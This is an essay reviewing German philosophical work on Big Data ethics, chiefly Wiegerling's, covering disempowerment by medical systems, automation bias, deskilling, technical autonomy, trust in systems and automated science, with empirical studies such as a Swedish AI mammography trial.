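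The corresponding heading in the 2018 report contrasts disempowerment with *empowerment* (*Ermächtigung*), which is different from relief. An implant that doses silently relieves the baker of work. If it also showed her how an hour of carrying flour affects her blood sugar, she would become better at managing her own illness and be less helpless without the implant.

### Opacity and the shift of power

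Many designers of assistive technology want it to disappear into the background. Wiegerling objects that users cannot control what they do not notice, so designers have to give up some of this convenience. He admits that most users are laypeople who will understand powerful systems less and less, but he does not count this alone as disempowerment as long as the controls are simple. The baker needs to know that the implant has released insulin and how to stop it, but she does not need to follow the calculation. Her doctor needs to know more. Wiegerling and Heil also worry that opaque systems in hospitals will obscure who is responsible for a mistake.

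In the 2018 report, Wiegerling and Heil then examine how power moves from medical staff to the systems. They expect that doctors will hardly be able to act against a system's instructions, but that hospitals will still need them to in a crisis. They compare such a doctor to Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. The comparison is good, but that landing depended on technology as well as human skill. Sullenberger chose the river, and the aircraft's computers helped keep it from stalling on the way down. He had also been flying for decades, while a doctor who has spent a career confirming a system's suggestions will have had less practice.

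Wiegerling and Heil maintain that systems do not decide. If so, systems cannot hold power either, and the power that nurses and doctors lose must go to other people, such as the manufacturers who write the program and the managers who buy it and set its thresholds. This reading makes the criticism more useful, because a hospital can question a manager. It also fits the principle of subsidiarity, which is about how people share power among themselves.

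Nerurkar's part of the report, on finance, covers both systems that gather and evaluate information for traders and fully automatic trading, especially high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. According to the ethics group's summary, the important changes are the worldwide interconnection of these systems and highly competitive artificial intelligences modelled on *Homo economicus*, a perfectly rational and self-interested person. Unlike a nurse, who can look at the patient before confirming a dose, a trader cannot consider each of thousands of trades a second, so Wiegerling's remedy of keeping a person involved in decisions cannot work for individual trades. People can only decide beforehand which strategies to allow and when to halt the market.

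### Improving what exists

Wiegerling's last ethical concern about health care is that people will optimise existing arrangements before judging them critically. Wiegerling and Heil explain that data encourage this because data describe what already exists, and it is easier to calculate an improvement to that than to create something new. After a year of readings, the baker's implant might be very well adjusted to her night shifts, but it would not prompt anyone to ask whether night work is bad for her diabetes or whether the bakery could open later.

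This is a risk, but it isn't inevitable. The same readings might show that her blood sugar is much steadier on holiday, which would give her a strong argument to put to her employer. But she or her doctor would have to look for that difference.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Much of this analysis is about what might happen, but a large trial has since tested one such system in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared two ways of screening about 106,000 Swedish women for breast cancer. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

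Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. This reduction is relief in Wiegerling's sense, and doctors kept the final say. The results also count against any general suspicion that statistical comparison makes medicine worse.

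The benefit to the women is less certain. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. For every 100 such cancers in the group without AI, there were about 88 in the group with it, and the detection rates imply that screening found about 282 cancers without AI and 363 with it. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have appeared later, and treating them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Wiegerling's concern about optimisation applies here, because a higher detection rate does not show which cancers are worth finding.

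The trial also doesn't show what happens to radiologists' skill, since most of them presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. Wiegerling and Heil warn that a loss of implicit knowledge could cancel the gains in quality. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such a loss in another field. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland. After the doctors began using AI for some examinations, the share of patients in whom they found precancerous growths without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed as well, but a fall of about a fifth is large enough to take the warning seriously.

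A doctor's final say does not guarantee much independence either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists assessed about 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. In the Swedish trial, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists looked at a woman's images. Doctors had approved this rule in advance, but nobody made the decision for each woman individually.

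### How standards shift

People's idea of what they ought to decide for themselves can change along with the technology, and this is harder to notice than a loss of skill, which can be measured. Selke, Biniok and colleagues (2018) include such a gradual change of ethical standards among the main results of *Ethische Standards für Big Data und deren Begründung*, an expert report for ABIDA. They analysed existing ethical guidelines and interviewed about 60 experts from research, the media, politics and other fields to find out which standards people appeal to and how they justify them.

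Their approach differs from Wiegerling's. He begins with values and asks whether an application threatens them, while Selke and colleagues reconstruct the standards people already use, including unstated ones. They treat legal norms as a "minimal ethics" and count them among the explicit justifications, whereas Wiegerling insists on keeping law and ethics apart. They also recommend measures, such as making technology more transparent and strengthening consumers' position.

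Selke and colleagues discuss the gradual change under headings that include convenience and habituation, utilitarian thinking, and an increasingly algorithmic image of the human being. In 2014 Wiegerling had observed that people who get used to assistive systems while healthy may find it easier to accept them when they are old or ill, which he mentioned as a possible advantage. But habituation also weakens his test for disempowerment, which depends on whether people are denied options they could reasonably expect. Someone who has never worked out an insulin dose will not miss being able to, and may sincerely report that the implant has taken nothing from her.

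Fixed values such as dignity and autonomy offer some protection, because they do not change whenever people's expectations do. But they are too general to show when a particular hospital has gone too far. To find out, the hospital would need to record how often staff overrule a system and whether they were right to, and occasionally have them work without it.

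## The 2020 volume and Wiegerling's later writing

Wiegerling, Nerurkar and Wadephul, who wrote ABIDA's ethics report, published the essay collection *Datafizierung und Big Data* (2020) a year after the project ended. The 249-page book has three parts. The first is about the transformation of science, the second about the limits of datafication and adaptation, and the third about how people understand themselves and how their values change. Most of the journal issue they edited in 2016 was about ethics, but this book begins with science.

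### Buschauer on adaptation

Regine Buschauer, who had also written for the 2016 issue, contributed *Das System setzt seine Grenzen nicht* ("The system does not set its limits"; Buschauer, 2020). She asks what "adaptation" and "system" mean today. Much of the current use of both words comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, which began in the 1940s. Buschauer argues that anyone who describes how technology is changing society should also examine the concepts they use.

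One of her examples is the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented to fellow cyberneticians in 1952. It had four connected electrical units. When a disturbance pushed one of them beyond its limits, a switch kept changing the connections more or less at random until the whole machine was stable again. Ashby considered this a model of adaptation. The engineer Julian Bigelow remarked that the homeostat might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". When Bigelow later pressed him for details, Ashby explained that an unstable machine "is doing the wrong thing".

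So "wrong" meant only "unstable", and systems that adapt to their users today have the same problem. Suppose a music service plays a listener more and more songs like the ones she didn't skip, and after a month she skips nothing. By Ashby's standard the service has adapted perfectly, whether she loves the music or has stopped listening.

Buschauer also examines how these concepts were used in politics. In 1969 the engineer Jay Forrester modelled the city as a system of industries, housing and people, with about 20 levels and many feedback loops. Drawing on a study by B. P. Bloomfield, Buschauer points out that Forrester attributed short-term thinking to the lower class, and that this helped to justify the "pressures" meant to keep the city in balance. Forrester's seemingly neutral description of a system thus included a judgment about poor people.

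Her question also applies to Wiegerling, who often writes about "adaptive" technology and largely takes the word from the engineers he criticises. He and the philosopher Željko Radinković defend this approach in the introduction to another journal issue, *Technikphilosophie im Zeitalter „autonomer Technik“* (Wiegerling and Radinković, 2024). They argue that people can only understand modern information technology through the visions behind it, so philosophers have to interpret a "history of the future". This makes sense for technology assessment, which is least useful when it comes too late. But it can lead philosophers to criticise a technology that works much more smoothly than anything people own. For example, if a music service recommends lullabies for months because a babysitter once played some, its users still have to choose their own music.

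### The 2023 monograph

Wiegerling turned the framework of the 2018 report into a book of his own, *Die ethische Bewertung von Big Data* ("The ethical evaluation of Big Data", 2023). He keeps the metaethical conditions, the guiding values and many of the old headings, in some cases almost word for word. He makes one small improvement to his list of the features of Big Data by replacing the "negligibility" of data quality with its "neglect", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

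He also covers high-speed trading, which had been Nerurkar's subject in 2018, as well as virtual reality, filter bubbles and authorship. The main additions are the disappearing interface between people and systems, trust in systems, results that nobody can reconstruct, and the automation of science. The following year he wrote the chapter on IT systems for a handbook of digital ethics, *Digitale Ethik* (Grimm, Trost and Zöllner, 2024).

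### Resistance

Wiegerling worries about the disappearing interface because of what he calls resistance (*Widerständigkeit*), the experience that things do not go as people want or expect. In *Exposition einer Theorie der Widerständigkeit* (Wiegerling, 2021) his examples include an arm that has gone to sleep and a conscience that holds someone back. Philosophers have used such experiences since the eighteenth century to argue that an external world exists. Wiegerling, more modestly, accepts that people partly construct their picture of reality but uses these experiences to argue that reality can't be only a construction, because constructions fail.

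Resistance in this sense is a relation between a person and a thing. In *Technische Autonomie und das Problem der Widerständigkeit* (2024), Wiegerling points out that hitting the water hurts an unpractised diver, while a skilled one hardly feels it. The skilled diver has learned from many painful dives, and Wiegerling thinks people acquire most abilities this way. He mentions navigation devices and pocket calculators as tools that can weaken a skill by removing the difficulty that trains it.

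Martin Heidegger observed in 1927 that people stop noticing most tools while the tools are working and notice them again when they break. Wiegerling believes systems that act on their own are different, because they are supposed to remove an obstacle before the user notices it. He thinks users then lose control, their grasp of reality and their ability to act. He compares the result to the land of Cockaigne (*Schlaraffenland*), where roast pigeons fly into people's mouths.

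Anti-lock brakes are a good test of this, since Wiegerling and Radinković count them as autonomous technology at the lowest level. On an icy road they release and reapply the pressure many times a second so the wheels don't lock. The driver only presses the pedal, but in many cars it shudders, and the driver learns that the road is slippery. The engineers have removed most of the danger but left a sign of it. A navigation system that steers a driver around a flooded road could likewise display a notice about the flood. Drivers who received forty such notices a day would stop reading them, so this only works for obstacles worth knowing about. Still, designers partly determine whether resistance disappears from view.

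Wiegerling also contradicts himself about relief. Early in the 2024 article he writes that technology is justified because it relieves people and gives them new options. Near the end he writes that the more people relieve themselves, the fewer options they have. The first statement is much more plausible as a general rule, since a family that buys a washing machine can do more with its week. The second is true in fewer cases, where the task, like working out an insulin dose, was also practice for something people will need later.

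### What a system would need to be autonomous

In their 2024 article, Wiegerling and Radinković mainly aim to show that "autonomous technology" is a misleading name. They describe datafication, digitisation, formalisation and automation as the four ideas that have guided computer science from the start, and technical autonomy as a fifth that goes beyond them. They use the term loosely, for technology that acts without further control once data or a command has set it going.

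In Kant's stronger sense, autonomous beings give themselves laws that they could want everyone to follow, and obey them even against their own wishes. Wiegerling tests systems against three conditions for action that he takes from the philosopher Peter Janich: an agent must be responsible for the consequences, set its own ends and choose suitable means. In his view, systems can only choose means. A route planner can choose between two roads but can't decide that the trip is pointless. To show that systems can't be responsible, he asks whether anyone would punish a robot by unscrewing its gripper.

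His most basic reason is that computers, like the natural sciences, deal in types. They can register what an event has in common with other events, but not what makes it this event, experienced by this person at this moment. He also comes close to defining "articulation" and "disarticulation", the paired terms from the 2018 report. He writes that they precede every attempt to grasp the world, and that for everything a measurement captures, there are data it does not capture. This confirms that he means a kind of selection, and that human knowledge depends on it too.

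Wiegerling writes that a technology would be autonomous only if it also refused to serve, but this test works less well than some of his others. Chatbots now refuse many requests, such as requests to write malicious software, yet they are still not autonomous by his other conditions, because a company trained them to refuse. Refusal is therefore poor evidence of autonomy unless we know what caused it.

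His example from art is weaker still. He argues that an AI can recombine features of Van Gogh's paintings but cannot create anything historically new. He compares its pictures to pieces that Bach assembled from his own earlier music for a single Sunday service, and thinks people are right to hardly perform those pieces any more. But Bach also assembled much of the Christmas Oratorio and the Mass in B minor from earlier pieces, and choirs perform both worldwide, so recombining old material can evidently produce great art. Wiegerling could reply that Bach chose what to reuse and knew why, but then his argument would depend on how the work was made, not on how new it is.

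Wiegerling connects all this with how people see themselves, the subject of the third part of the 2020 volume. Freud had described Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis as three humiliations of humanity. Wiegerling adds brain research that denies free will as the fourth and technical autonomy as the fifth. He notes that these two are inconsistent, because people who deny that humans have a will of their own can hardly grant one to an artefact.

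### Trust in systems

The longest discussion in the 2023 monograph, at more than twenty pages, is about recognition and trust. Wiegerling treats trust in systems as a secondary form of trust that depends on something else, and regards it as inappropriate. He also connects it with the faith that numbers are incorruptible.

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had stayed in bed one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. If Wiegerling is right that systems have no intentions, they can't betray people. A patient can rely on an insulin implant, but would be trusting the manufacturer, the doctor and whoever inspected the device.

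Numbers are similar. Even a thermometer that works properly gives a misleading reading if someone hangs it in the sun. Relying on the reading is sensible when one has good reason to trust the people who chose where to hang it.

Hardly anyone in ABIDA's survey wanted a computer to decide alone, so very few Germans professed this faith in 2017. But people may defer to a system they would not endorse in a survey, as many of the radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues did.

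### Results that nobody can reconstruct

Wiegerling points out that a result from flowing data sometimes cannot be repeated. He concludes that such a result is useless for science, though it may be adequate for controlling an industrial process.

For example, a waterworks might estimate demand with a program that adds nine tenths of its last estimate to one tenth of the newest reading, then deletes the reading. If the estimate is now 50, the last estimate and the reading could both have been 50, or they could have been 48 and 68, since 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 68 = 50. Infinitely many other pairs would give the same answer, so nobody can work back from the estimate to the data, even though the pumps run well.

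Wiegerling is right to the extent that a scientist who wanted to use the estimate could not check it. But this is because the readings were deleted, and storing them would solve the problem even if the event could not be repeated. In February 1987, three detectors registered about two dozen neutrinos from an exploding star within a few seconds. Physicists still use the measurements, even though that star will not explode again, because the teams kept their records and others can analyse them.

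Storage does not help with the separate problem of opacity. Someone with all the data and the program could rerun a large neural network, get exactly the same answer and still not understand why the network gave it.

### The automation of science

In the monograph, Wiegerling links the automation of science to a loss of its claims to validity. His later introduction with Radinković is more favourable to automation. They write that systems acting on their own can help professionals find new connections and insights, and refer to machine-generated gains in knowledge. Whether such gains can be valid science depends on how people can check them.

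Mathematics now provides a clear case. In October 2026 OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, each involving three statements, and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. According to the hypothesis, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with any method. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones.

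Anyone can rerun that check. The result holds whether or not people can retrace how the AI found the proof, just as people can accept that benzene is a ring without repeating August Kekulé's daydream of a snake biting its own tail. Wiegerling argues that nothing ever becomes evident to a machine, because this would require self-awareness, but the proof is valid even if he is right. People still have to make sure that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original conjecture, and they usually also want to know why the conjecture is true.

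The proof checker also fits Wiegerling's theory surprisingly well. He counts contradictions and violations of a system's axioms as logical resistance. The program exposes its users to this resistance by rejecting every faulty step, whereas his land of Cockaigne would hide it from them.

An opaque prediction cannot be checked this way. Suppose a program gives each of 1,000 patients an 80 percent chance of dying within six months. If about 800 die, the program is reliable for patients like these, but this result is little evidence that it was right about any one of them. This is Wiegerling's point about types and single events in statistical form. The program's record also loses some of its value whenever the program updates itself, because the record then describes an earlier version. Wiegerling's worry about validity is therefore justified for predictions of this kind, especially when people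 rarely compare them with what happened.

Most research lies somewhere between these cases, since scientists can test a hypothesis by experiment wherever it came from. But experiments take time. A laboratory that can test 10 ideas a month leaves two untested if it has 12, and 190 if a program supplies 200. As the earlier stages of research become easier, the bottleneck may therefore move to later ones such as testing and checking.

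The cost of testing, which already limits Wadephul's proposal to use Big Data as a source of hypotheses, would then matter even more. This would also give some support to Wiegerling's account of resistance. If the cost of producing ideas falls much faster than the cost of experiments, scientists will have to choose more carefully which ideas to test, and they will be more tempted to believe the others without testing them.
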